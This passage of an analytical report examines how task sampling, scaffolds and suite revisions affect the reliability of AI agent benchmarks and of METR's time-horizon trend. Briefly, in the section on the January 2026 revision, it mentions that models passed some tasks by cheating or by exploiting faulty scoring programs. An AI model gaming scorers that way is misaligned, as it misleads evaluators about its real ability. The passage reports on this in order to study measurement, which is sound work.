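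In one of Srinivasan's checks on τ²-bench, reliability fell from 0.752 on the full set of tasks to zero on the hardest quarter. Having a quarter as many tasks would by itself lower it only to about 0.43. A reliability of zero means that the estimated variance between agents was zero, which can happen when nearly every agent fails. Time horizons depend most on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, so a suite's average reliability may be a poor guide to how well it measures the newest models.

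### Rankings of systems and rankings of models

Hardy and colleagues also analysed each benchmark separately. The next table gives some of the variance shares and the reliability of two rankings, one of systems (a model with its scaffold) and one of models regardless of scaffold.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model share | Model-by-task share | Model-by-scaffold share | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models |
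|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2.4% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 0.935 | 0.182 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 11.3% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.972 | 0.841 |
| GAIA | 165 | 4.2% | 10.2% | 7.9% | 0.990 | 0.318 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.9% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.974 | 0.148 |
| SciCode | 65 | 5.7% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.975 | 0.811 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.987 | 0.628 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 14.2% | 5.9% | 13.0% | 0.993 | 0.543 |
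| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0.944 | 0.572 |
| USACO | 307 | 4.9% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 0.994 | 0.375 |

The variance from the model-by-task interaction ranges from less than half the variance between models on SWE-bench Verified Mini to about two and a half times that variance on Online-Mind2Web. Yet the reliability for systems is above 0.93 on every benchmark, because each has at least 33 tasks. The systems should therefore rank in much the same order on another set of tasks of the same kind and size.

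GAIA shows why the two reliabilities differ so much. When the object of measurement is the system, the differences between models, the differences between scaffolds and the model-by-scaffold interaction all count as signal. Together they make up 31.5% of GAIA's variance. The error comes from the two interactions with tasks and random variation between runs, which total 40.5%. Averaging over 165 tasks reduces this to about 0.25%, so the reliability is about 0.99.

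When the object of measurement is the model, the signal is only 4.2% of the variance. The model-by-scaffold interaction, at 7.9%, counts as error, and adding tasks does not reduce it. Tasks and runs contribute another 0.2% of error, so the reliability is 4.2/(4.2 + 7.9 + 0.2), or 0.34. The published value of 0.318 differs slightly because it is a median over the plausible values, not a ratio of averages.

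This calculation assumes that each model uses one scaffold. Every benchmark has two or three scaffolds, but the published shares roughly reproduce the table's reliabilities for models only on that assumption. So the low figures apply to model rankings obtained with a single scaffold. By the same formula, running every model with two scaffolds would raise GAIA's reliability for models to about 0.51.

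The reliability figures for systems depend partly on the estimation method, because the variance between scaffolds counts as signal and is hard to estimate well from only two or three scaffolds. On GAIA, the scaffold share of variance is 19% under the Bayesian method but 3% under a frequentist fit of the same formula. Recalculating the reliabilities from the frequentist shares lowers AssistantBench from 0.935 to about 0.82 and τ-bench Airline from 0.944 to about 0.89. The other seven benchmarks stay at 0.94 or more, so the main finding still holds.

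The choice of scale matters more. All these reliabilities are on the log-odds scale, which stretches small differences between very low scores. Every model in the SciCode data solves fewer than 10% of the tasks, and on this scale the gap between solving 1% and 2% is as large as the gap between 50% and 67%. Hardy and colleagues also published variance shares for the raw pass-or-fail results, and with those the formula gives SciCode a reliability for models of only about 0.43, compared with 0.811 on the log-odds scale.

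Absolute scores are even less reliable, because task difficulty no longer cancels out. Hardy and colleagues found that the absolute reliability for models was near zero on several of the nine benchmarks, and concluded that these data are too noisy to support reliable claims about a model's absolute score.

### Scaffolds compared with tasks

Hardy and colleagues define an inter-scaffold reliability to measure how much the scaffold alone can change a ranking. It is roughly the correlation to expect between models' scores on the same tasks under two different scaffolds. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The intervals are wide but do not overlap. A model that does well with one scaffold on CORE-Bench Hard will probably do well with another, whereas on Online-Mind2Web its rank under one scaffold gives little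 indication of its rank under the other.

Scaffolds also change which tasks get solved. Across the nine benchmarks, the scaffold-by-task interaction accounts for 5.5% of the variance and the model-by-task interaction for 4.0%, with an estimated 84% probability that the scaffold-by-task share is larger. In separate analyses of each benchmark, the scaffold-by-task share is larger on five and smaller on four. The biggest gap is on Online-Mind2Web, at 16.3% against 2.3%. Two scaffolds can have similar total scores there while succeeding on quite different websites.

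If scaffolds improve along with models, and each model runs in the best scaffold available at its release, the slope of the trend measures their combined progress. No choice of tasks can separate the two contributions. Using the same scaffold for every model removes differences between scaffolds, but the trend would still be too steep if that scaffold happened to suit newer models better.

### Separating weak spots from bad luck

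The model-by-task interaction is the component that matters most for task sampling and one of the hardest to measure. The Bayesian estimate for the nine benchmarks is 4.0% of the variance, while the frequentist fit gives 0.4%. A distance-based method, which measures differences between results without assuming normal distributions, gives 24%. Hardy and colleagues regard distance-based figures as an upper bound, partly because the method tends to attribute unexplained variation to the interactions.

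The disagreement arises because the leaderboard repeats too few runs to separate the interaction from luck. Its 29,923 runs cover 18,856 model-task pairs, or about 1.6 runs per pair, and a second run usually uses a different scaffold.

This makes little difference to the reliability of single-run rankings, because the interaction and run-to-run variation both shrink as tasks are added, and their combined share is similar in the two log-odds fits (20.8% in the Bayesian fit, 24.0% in the frequentist). It matters a lot to an evaluator choosing between more tasks and more runs, since extra runs reduce only the run-to-run variation.

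Experiments with many repeats can separate the two. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran every configuration 30 times on six benchmarks, from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. It compared 12 models and, separately, ten reasoning strategies that all used GPT-4.1 Nano. These were reasoning tests, so the results may not carry over to agents that work through long tasks with tools.

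Repeat effects accounted for 0.6% of the variance in the comparison of models and 1.2% in the comparison of strategies. Most of the variance came from differences in question difficulty and from systems doing unusually well or badly on particular questions or whole benchmarks.

The 1% figure understates the role of luck, because the repeat effect measures only whether one whole pass through a benchmark went better than another. Luck on individual questions largely averages out within a pass and ends up in the unexplained remainder, which was 26.7% for models and 24.8% for strategies. Even small differences between passes can reverse a close ranking. On one benchmark, the leading strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

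In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, using three models and two scaffolds. A system's score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of words.

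These findings are consistent with each other. If a system passes half its tasks, its pass/fail results have a variance of 0.25. If luck on individual tasks accounted for a quarter of that variance, the average over 500 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. That is negligible compared with a rise of tens of points, but it can determine which of two similar models appears to be ahead.

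### Estimates from a handful of models

The reliability of an estimate of variance between models depends on the sample of models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* has 60,112 scored evaluations, twice as many runs as the agent leaderboard, but only six models. Its generalizability coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the score's ranking of models could be anywhere from useless to very good.

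In that study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. Scaffolds had a small effect on average, but some had large and opposite effects on different models. One scaffold splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Such interactions between scaffold and model can reorder a ranking even though they nearly cancel in the average.

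More runs per model would not have narrowed the interval much, as a textbook calculation shows. If the models are random draws from a normal distribution and the evaluator measures each one perfectly, the 95% interval for the variance between them still runs from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate with six models, compared with about 0.7 to 1.5 times with 54.

By this standard, the estimates of model variance from the agent leaderboard are fairly solid. When Hardy and colleagues removed one model at a time and used a frequentist fit, models' share of the variance stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%. Benchmarks were less interchangeable, and removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered reliability more than removing any other benchmark.

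Their estimates for scaffolds are much weaker. With only two scaffolds, the same textbook interval runs from 0.2 to about 1,000 times the estimate, so almost nothing can be learned from a single benchmark about how much scaffolds vary in general. The published intervals are narrower because they also rely on Bayesian assumptions and data from other benchmarks. USACO is an extreme case, with 13 models but only 14 model-scaffold pairs, so at most one model ran with both scaffolds.

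### Why a snapshot cannot settle the slope

All these studies compare models from roughly one period, and none includes release date in its decomposition. Their reliability estimates therefore apply to rankings, and could be too high or too low for a trend.

These decompositions may be too pessimistic about trends, because a trend covers a wider range of ability than a leaderboard does, and the coefficient rises with that range. Hardy and colleagues point out that current frontier models are often similar.

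They may also be too optimistic, because a ranking can be reliable while the slope is wrong. Tasks on which progress is unusually fast or slow cause an error in the slope that adding more models cannot reduce. A decomposition without release dates does not separate these differences in speed from every other reason why a model might suit a task.

To estimate roughly how much this matters, we can start with the leaderboard's variances on the log-odds scale, about 0.61 for models and 0.77 for the model-by-task interaction. We assume that the release dates of the 54 models have a standard deviation of half a year, and that release date explains all the differences in ability between models. (Both assumptions are invented.) Ability then rises by about 1.6 log-odds units per year. We also assume that the suite has 50 unrelated tasks and that there are no other sources of error.

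The choice of tasks would give the slope a standard error of about 16% if the whole interaction came from progress being faster on some tasks than on others, and about 2% if none of it did. The variance components are the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator would need to test models released over a longer period on the same tasks and check whether the tasks that favour newer models do so consistently.

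## What happens to the trend when the tasks of one suite are resampled or removed

METR has tested models released over several years on largely the same tasks, so researchers can directly check how far the slope of the trend moves when they change the set of tasks and refit. A bootstrap redraws the whole suite at random thousands of times. A deletion test removes one chosen group of tasks.

### How METR's bootstrap works

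The bootstrap uses the suite as a stand-in for the universe that the tasks came from. Drawing from the suite at random, with replacement, imitates drawing a new suite from the universe. METR's procedure has four steps:

1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the real suite. The 2026 suite has 79 families. A typical draw contains about 50 of them, some more than once, and misses the other 29.
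2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each drawn task, draw runs in the same way.
4. Recalculate the family weights, refit each model's success curve and fit a new line through the horizons.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the published interval.

Resampling starts with task families because the tasks within a family are so similar. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of calculating uncertainty and finds that methods that ignore this grouping give biased estimates of performance.

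Resampling whole tasks also stops a large number of runs from making the results look too certain. The curve fitting treats all runs as independent, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian call "certainly wrong", but the bootstrap intervals do not depend on it. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), METR's public data contain 41,629 runs on the 170 tasks of the 2025 suite and 24,008 runs on the 228 tasks of the 2026 suite. The intervals are generally wider for the 2025 suite despite its extra runs, which are partly due to METR testing more models on it.

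Resampling families, tasks and runs together probably makes the intervals slightly too wide. The differences between families already include some chance variation from which tasks and runs each family contains, and resampling tasks and runs within families counts that variation again.

### The intervals

METR published the doubling times and intervals in this table when it introduced the 2026 suite. The standard errors are rough conversions from the intervals.

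| Models released | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 8% |
| Since 2023 | 2025 | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 13% |
| Since 2023 | 2026 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 11% |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of their original paper, reported a similar result for models released up to early 2025, with a doubling time of 207 days and an interval of 166 to 240. So random variation in which tasks and runs are sampled typically makes the estimated doubling time wrong by about a tenth, or 14 days for the 2026 suite.

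The horizons of single models are much less certain. The next table gives METR's 95% intervals in minutes.

| Model | 2025 suite | 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.5 to 10.3 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 to 94 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 48 to 165 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 68 to 281 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 to 1,268 | 170 to 729 |

Most of these intervals extend about a factor of two either side of the estimate. The exception is Claude Opus 4.5 on the 2025 suite, where the upper end was 4.4 times the estimate. That suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The 2026 suite has 31 such tasks, and the upper end fell to 2.3 times. Before that change, Thomas Kwa wrote for METR (2026) that he had no idea whether the model's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

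### Why the slope is surer than the points

In the revised paper, the trend runs from GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3, with 110 minutes. That is almost 12 doublings, so an error of a factor of two at either end would change the number of doublings by less than a tenth. Kwa likewise says it hardly matters for the slope whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The same error would matter more for the trend since 2023, which covers only about six and a half doublings.

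Errors also partly cancel when they affect every model in the same way. Suppose two models' horizons are four doublings apart and each has a standard error of half a doubling. If the two errors are unrelated, the gap between the models has a standard error of 0.71 doublings, or 18% of the gap. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because both models were tested on the same tasks, the standard error falls to 0.32 doublings, or 8%.

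The slope also matters more for forecasts than a single model's horizon does. In the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues used the example of o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. At that pace, it would take about 4.8 years to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The date would be only 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

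### Does every model get the same redrawn tasks?

Whether all models get the same redrawn tasks does not affect the interval around a single model's horizon, but it greatly affects the interval around a slope. Giving each model its own draw has two opposite effects. It adds an error that the real suite does not have, because one model may get easier tasks than another. But it also lets errors average out across models, which does not happen when models with similar horizons depend on the same tasks.

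METR's descriptions leave some doubt about whether its bootstrap for the trend uses the same draw of tasks for every model. In March 2026 METR wrote that it runs the bootstrap independently for each model, which taken literally means separate draws. But Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the individual horizon estimates because an easy or hard sample of tasks moves all the horizons together. A bootstrap reproduces that shared movement only if the models share each draw.

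The published intervals fit shared draws better than separate ones. METR's trend since 2023 on the 2026 suite uses 11 models, whose horizons each have a standard error of about half a doubling. Given these models' approximate release dates, separate draws should produce a 95% interval for the slope that extends about 15% either way, but the published interval extends about 20%. That width makes sense if neighbouring models share their errors but the oldest and newest models share them only partly. This calculation is rough, so it makes shared draws likely but does not prove them.

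*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, fits a single statistical model to all the AI models and tasks, with one difficulty per task that applies to every AI model. The estimated doubling time is 4.3 months (about 131 days), with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months (113 to 155 days). This is close to METR's result, which gives some reassurance about the size of the interval.

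### Tasks compared with other sources of error

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues compared how much several sources of error changed the forecast date at which the horizon would reach one working month if the past trend continued. For each source, they altered the data at random 10,000 times and recorded the spread of dates. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the list of models. They also tried ten combinations of task weights and regularization (a penalty that keeps the fitted curves from becoming too steep), and multiplied the human times by random errors of a realistic size.

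With all sources of uncertainty combined, the 80% interval for the date was about two years wide, with a central estimate in late 2029. Tasks and runs together contributed most of that uncertainty. The tasks probably accounted for nearly all of that share, since repeated runs at the same task rarely give different results.

The choice of period for fitting the trend affected the forecast about as much as all the uncertainty included in that interval. When Kwa and colleagues fitted only the models from 2024 and 2025, the forecast date became roughly two years earlier. They had little confidence in this faster trend because it was based on only six models. They also thought that most of the uncertainty lay outside the analysis, in future changes to the trend and in how well the tasks represent real work.

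METR calculates its interval by resampling the tasks while keeping the models fixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of AI coding agents, extends METR's trend but resamples the models 10,000 times instead of the tasks, so its forecast bands leave out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. Either interval alone understates the full uncertainty about the pace of progress.

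### Removing particular tasks

Unlike the bootstrap, which estimates how much a typical redraw of the tasks changes the results, deletion tests can identify which tasks matter. METR's 2026 suite combines three collections: HCAST, with 157 software tasks that take from a minute to many hours; RE-Bench, with five day-long machine-learning research problems; and SWAA, with 66 single-step tasks that take seconds. The instructions and solutions for 34 of these 228 tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training.

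METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, some up and some down, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Four RE-Bench tasks explain most of that fall. In one of them, the model has to repair a damaged language model. The previous version, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs on the four tasks, compared with 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6.

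Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. This counts against leaked answers as an explanation. The tasks all involve optimizing something, and Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at that kind of work. METR suspects that the result simply shows how much a few tasks can change a model's horizon. In generalizability theory, this is a model-by-task interaction, which here happens to fall on tasks near the model's limit.

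If Opus 4.6 were added to the 11 models in the trend since 2023, lowering its horizon by 40% would make the slope only about 4% shallower. This calculation uses approximate release dates and leaves the other models' horizons unchanged.

METR found that removing the SWAA tasks changes the horizons of recent models by less than 10%. Models released before 2023 score zero on all the other tasks, so Kwa and colleagues used the longer tasks alone to fit a trend for 2023 to 2025. This trend was about 20% faster than the full trend since 2019, which they took as broad agreement. Because the two trends also cover different years, the 20% difference could come from the tasks, from a real acceleration or from both.

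### METR's ranking of the errors

By March 2026, the best models were solving most of the suite, and METR reviewed possible errors in its horizon estimates. It judged that the most important source of uncertainty was the task distribution, meaning which kinds of task the suite contains at each length.

| Source of error | METR's estimate of the effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | Often a factor of two either way |
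| Shape of the fitted success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Including the public tasks | Usually 5% to 10%, but 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

This ranking applies to single horizons. A ranking by effect on the slope could differ, because part of the error from the draw of tasks cancels in the slope. METR estimates that errors in human times had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting them would lower only the newest points and make the recent slope shallower. METR's bootstrap does not cover these errors, because it treats each task's human time as fixed.

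### The dispute over thin task ranges

The December 2025 blog post *How to game the METR plot* objected that very few tasks had determined the recent results. The best models' horizons during 2025 were mostly between one and four hours. Only 14 tasks in the 2025 suite were in that range, and six of those took between two and four hours.

The critic's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model had failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. The critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model in a skill with dangerous uses, in which case the low horizon partly reflected the company's policy on one subject.

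The critic also argued that a company could raise its score deliberately or by accident. HCAST's documentation describes what each task is about, so a company could train on similar problems. One or two extra successes would noticeably raise its horizon.

A commenter quoted scores on the suite of about 70% for GPT-5 and about 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was roughly twice as long. If the family weights are ignored, that difference is eight or nine tasks out of 170. By this estimate, solving one more task would add about 8% to the horizon, and solving two more would add about 18%.

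The 14 tasks alone would give only a rough estimate of the horizon. Suppose a model always passes half of all such tasks and always fails the other half. Its success rate on 14 unrelated tasks would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. On a curve with a steepness of 0.7 per doubling, that error corresponds to about three-quarters of a doubling of the horizon, so the 95% interval would extend nearly a factor of three in either direction. METR's intervals are usually narrower because the fitted curve also uses results from shorter and longer tasks.

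The shape of the logistic curve therefore matters, and the critic suspected that it produced the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that other curves also give an exponential trend. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter had estimated the horizons using only tasks of nearby lengths, without assuming a logistic curve. The intervals became somewhat wider, but the trend stayed similar.

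METR's staff agreed with much of the complaint that there were too few tasks. One of the original paper's authors disagreed with some of the post but listed the limited number and range of tasks among the main reasons people overrate time horizons. In a January 2026 article for METR, Kwa explained that the team had chosen quality over quantity because tasks and human timings were so expensive. Kwa wrote that the number of tasks had been adequate at first, but the shortage of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem.

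Another reply was that the evidence for exponential growth does not depend on 14 tasks, because the record covers six years. That is a good defence of the long-run trend, but it does not show whether progress sped up in 2025. A commenter objected that people most want to know the recent pace, and the evidence for it comes largely from the range with few tasks.

### What resampling cannot reveal

The bootstrap can only resample the tasks that METR already has. If a model passed every task in the suite, it would also pass every task in every resample, so the results would not vary between resamples. The intervals become unreliable well before that point. No task in the 2026 suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR has labelled measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

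Resampling the tasks cannot reveal a bias that all the long tasks share. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Kwa reports that Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, warned that a systematic error in those estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Every resample would repeat the error, so the confidence interval would not widen.

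The way METR chooses tasks could have a similar effect. Kwa explains that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that current models fail but might manage in a year or two. METR tries to keep them equally fair to people and models. If the selection still favours or penalizes models, resampling those tasks will not correct that bias.

Kwa also gives an example of a result that falls far outside the interval when the type of task changes. METR applied the same method to tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. The bootstrap intervals for the software suite usually allow for a factor of about two. They could not have reflected the larger gap because none of the original tasks required a mouse.

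## What happens to the trend when the suite is changed

In January 2026 METR changed part of its suite and remeasured 14 of the models it had already tested, which makes it possible to compare the trend before and after.

### The January 2026 revision

METR removed 15 of the 170 old tasks, altered 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. All the new tasks came from HCAST, the largest of the suite's three collections. METR had left them out of the original study, and they later passed its quality checks. The removals and alterations mostly dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that a model could pass by cheating. METR also revised the human completion time for 26 of the altered tasks. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

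| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | None |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | −19% |

METR describes the new pace since 2023 as 20% more rapid, but a 21% shorter doubling time means 26% more doublings per year. From Claude Opus 4.5's new horizon of 320 minutes, reaching a horizon of one working month would take about 27 months at the old pace and 21 months at the new one.

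The figure since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR reused its old results for the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the early end of the trend line could not move. The results that changed most also had little influence on the long trend, as the horizons of individual models show.

| Model | Horizon, old suite (minutes) | Horizon, new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
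| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The two GPT-4 versions are fairly close to the average release date in the trend since 2019, so lowering them moves the line down without tilting it much. They are at the start of the trend since 2023, so lowering them makes that line steeper.

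Comparing two models shows the size of the effect. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 749 days after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. On the old suite, the horizon rose from 8.5 to 289 minutes between them, a factor of 34, or 5.1 doublings of 147 days each. On the new suite, it rose from 3.6 to 320 minutes, a factor of 89, or 6.5 doublings of 116 days each. Nearly 90% of the extra 1.4 doublings comes from GPT-4's lower result on the new suite.

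The effect looks typical with this pair only by chance. If the starting point is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the doubling time falls from 172 to 151 days, a change of 12% instead of 21%.

The revision was aimed at long tasks, yet it cut GPT-4's horizon, which is only a few minutes, by 57%. One possible reason is that horizons this short are hard to estimate precisely. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI models. If a model's success rate falls by only 5 percentage points each time task length doubles, a few harder tasks that lower its success rate by 5 points will halve its horizon. If the rate falls by 15 points per doubling, the same loss shortens the horizon by only about 20%. The fall in GPT-4's horizon may therefore reflect a small change in how many tasks it passed.

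### Tasks, models, software and chance

METR changed the list of models and the evaluation software at the same time as the tasks. Each new measurement also used new runs, whose results vary by chance.

The list of models made little difference. A straight line through the six models in the table above, all measured on both suites, gives a doubling time of 172 days with the old horizons and 137 with the new ones. This 20% fall is almost the same as the published 21%. Changing only the two GPT-4 results would shorten the doubling time to 145 days, so they account for nearly three-quarters of the steepening.

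The software needs more care because it includes the scaffold and the prompts. METR moved from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, a widely used one from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran three models on both suites with both systems, which separates the effect of the software from that of the suite. The table gives the models' horizons in minutes, and the last row gives the number of doublings between GPT-4o and o3.

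| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Doublings, GPT-4o to o3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Changing the tasks adds about 0.9 doublings with either software, and changing the software adds about 0.3 with either set of tasks. The tasks therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the change between these two models. This split is approximate, because METR rounded the results on the new tasks to whole minutes and each horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two, but it agrees with METR's view that the software was a relatively small part of the change. The fall in the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 cannot come from the software, because METR still used Vivaria to run that model on the new tasks.

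The change of tasks could have moved the slope by chance, or because the new tasks differ systematically from the old ones. The old suite's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which just includes the new estimate of 131 days. METR points out that this test is too lenient, because the interval reflects the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the old tasks stayed in the suite.

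A rough calculation can allow for the overlap. If the slope behaves like an average over unrelated tasks, and two suites of n₁ and n₂ tasks have m tasks in common, the variance of the difference between their slopes is

σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ − 2m/(n₁n₂))

Here σ² is the variance that a single task would contribute, and its value follows from the old suite's standard error of about 13%. If the two suites had no tasks in common, their slopes would typically differ by 17%. With 155 shared tasks, the typical difference would be 8%, or 12% if only the 102 unaltered tasks count as shared. The actual change was 23% on the same logarithmic scale, which is two to three times the difference that chance would typically produce given the overlap.

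This calculation probably overstates how surprising the change is, because the overlap was smaller among the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models, and because the software caused part of the change. Still, the calculation supports METR's conclusion that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR attributes this difference to having added tasks without rigid selection criteria.

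Some of the change may also be a correction. If a model used to pass a task by exploiting a faulty scoring program, removing the task makes the estimate more accurate, because the old result was not a valid sample from the intended universe of tasks. METR's comparison does not separate the effect of repairing old tasks from that of adding new ones, so the 34-day difference between the two estimates cannot be attributed to task sampling error alone.

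### Why results above 16 hours became unreliable

The larger suite could measure stronger models, but only for a few months. On 8 May 2026, METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR published in March 2026, shows how the problem arises.

A good estimate of a model's horizon needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, but no task in the suite took more than 30 hours. On a typical success curve, with a steepness of 0.6 per doubling of task length, a model with a 16-hour horizon would still pass about 37% of 30-hour tasks. A model with a 32-hour horizon would pass about 51% of them, so it would be more likely than not to pass each task in the suite. Its horizon would be beyond the longest task and could be estimated only by extrapolating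 along the assumed curve.

The two models would also be hard to tell apart on the long tasks that do exist. They would succeed on about 65% and 77% of eight-hour tasks. With 31 such tasks, random task selection alone could give either success rate a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points.

When a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, its results on easy tasks can distort the estimate. In an experiment, METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted logistic curve shallower. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

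The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. METR calculated that about 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. With this much error, the tasks with the longest estimates tend to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated. Capping every task's length at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, so badly overestimated tasks are not the main reason for the long horizons.

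Mistakes in the analysis also had larger effects here. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty that made the curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The trend since 2023 spans six and a half doublings, and a 20% error at one end is about a third of a doubling, so it would change the slope by roughly 5%.

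Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the faster trend, also noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 was far above the trend in 50% horizons, but its 80% horizon was on a straight line with those of o3 and GPT-5.2. One commenter took this as evidence that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% horizons. That is plausible, because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon and falls where the suite has more tasks. But this comparison also calls for caution because, according to METR's analysis, errors in task lengths tend to make 80% horizons too low.

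More long tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### The November 2026 update

METR's next update added tasks estimated to take humans much longer, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

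A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between January's figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. So the recent pace still looks fast after a second change of tasks. This is only weak evidence that the choice of tasks doesn't matter, because the set of models also changed and the estimate depends on the period.

Horizon levels are harder to compare across suites than the pace of growth. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the earlier suite, which could barely measure the model. The 27-hour horizon in November comes from harder tasks. A line between the two figures would show only 1.2 doublings in nine and a half months, or a doubling time of about eight months. This apparent sharp slowdown would come from joining results on different tasks.

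The open-ended tasks change what the suite is meant to represent. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested. They also found that models have improved on tasks that are hard to score.

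Weak results on designing evaluations concern a wider range of work than the earlier coding trend, and models start from a lower level in that wider range. The results therefore do not mean that the coding trend came from an unlucky sample of tasks.

### Trends on other people's tasks

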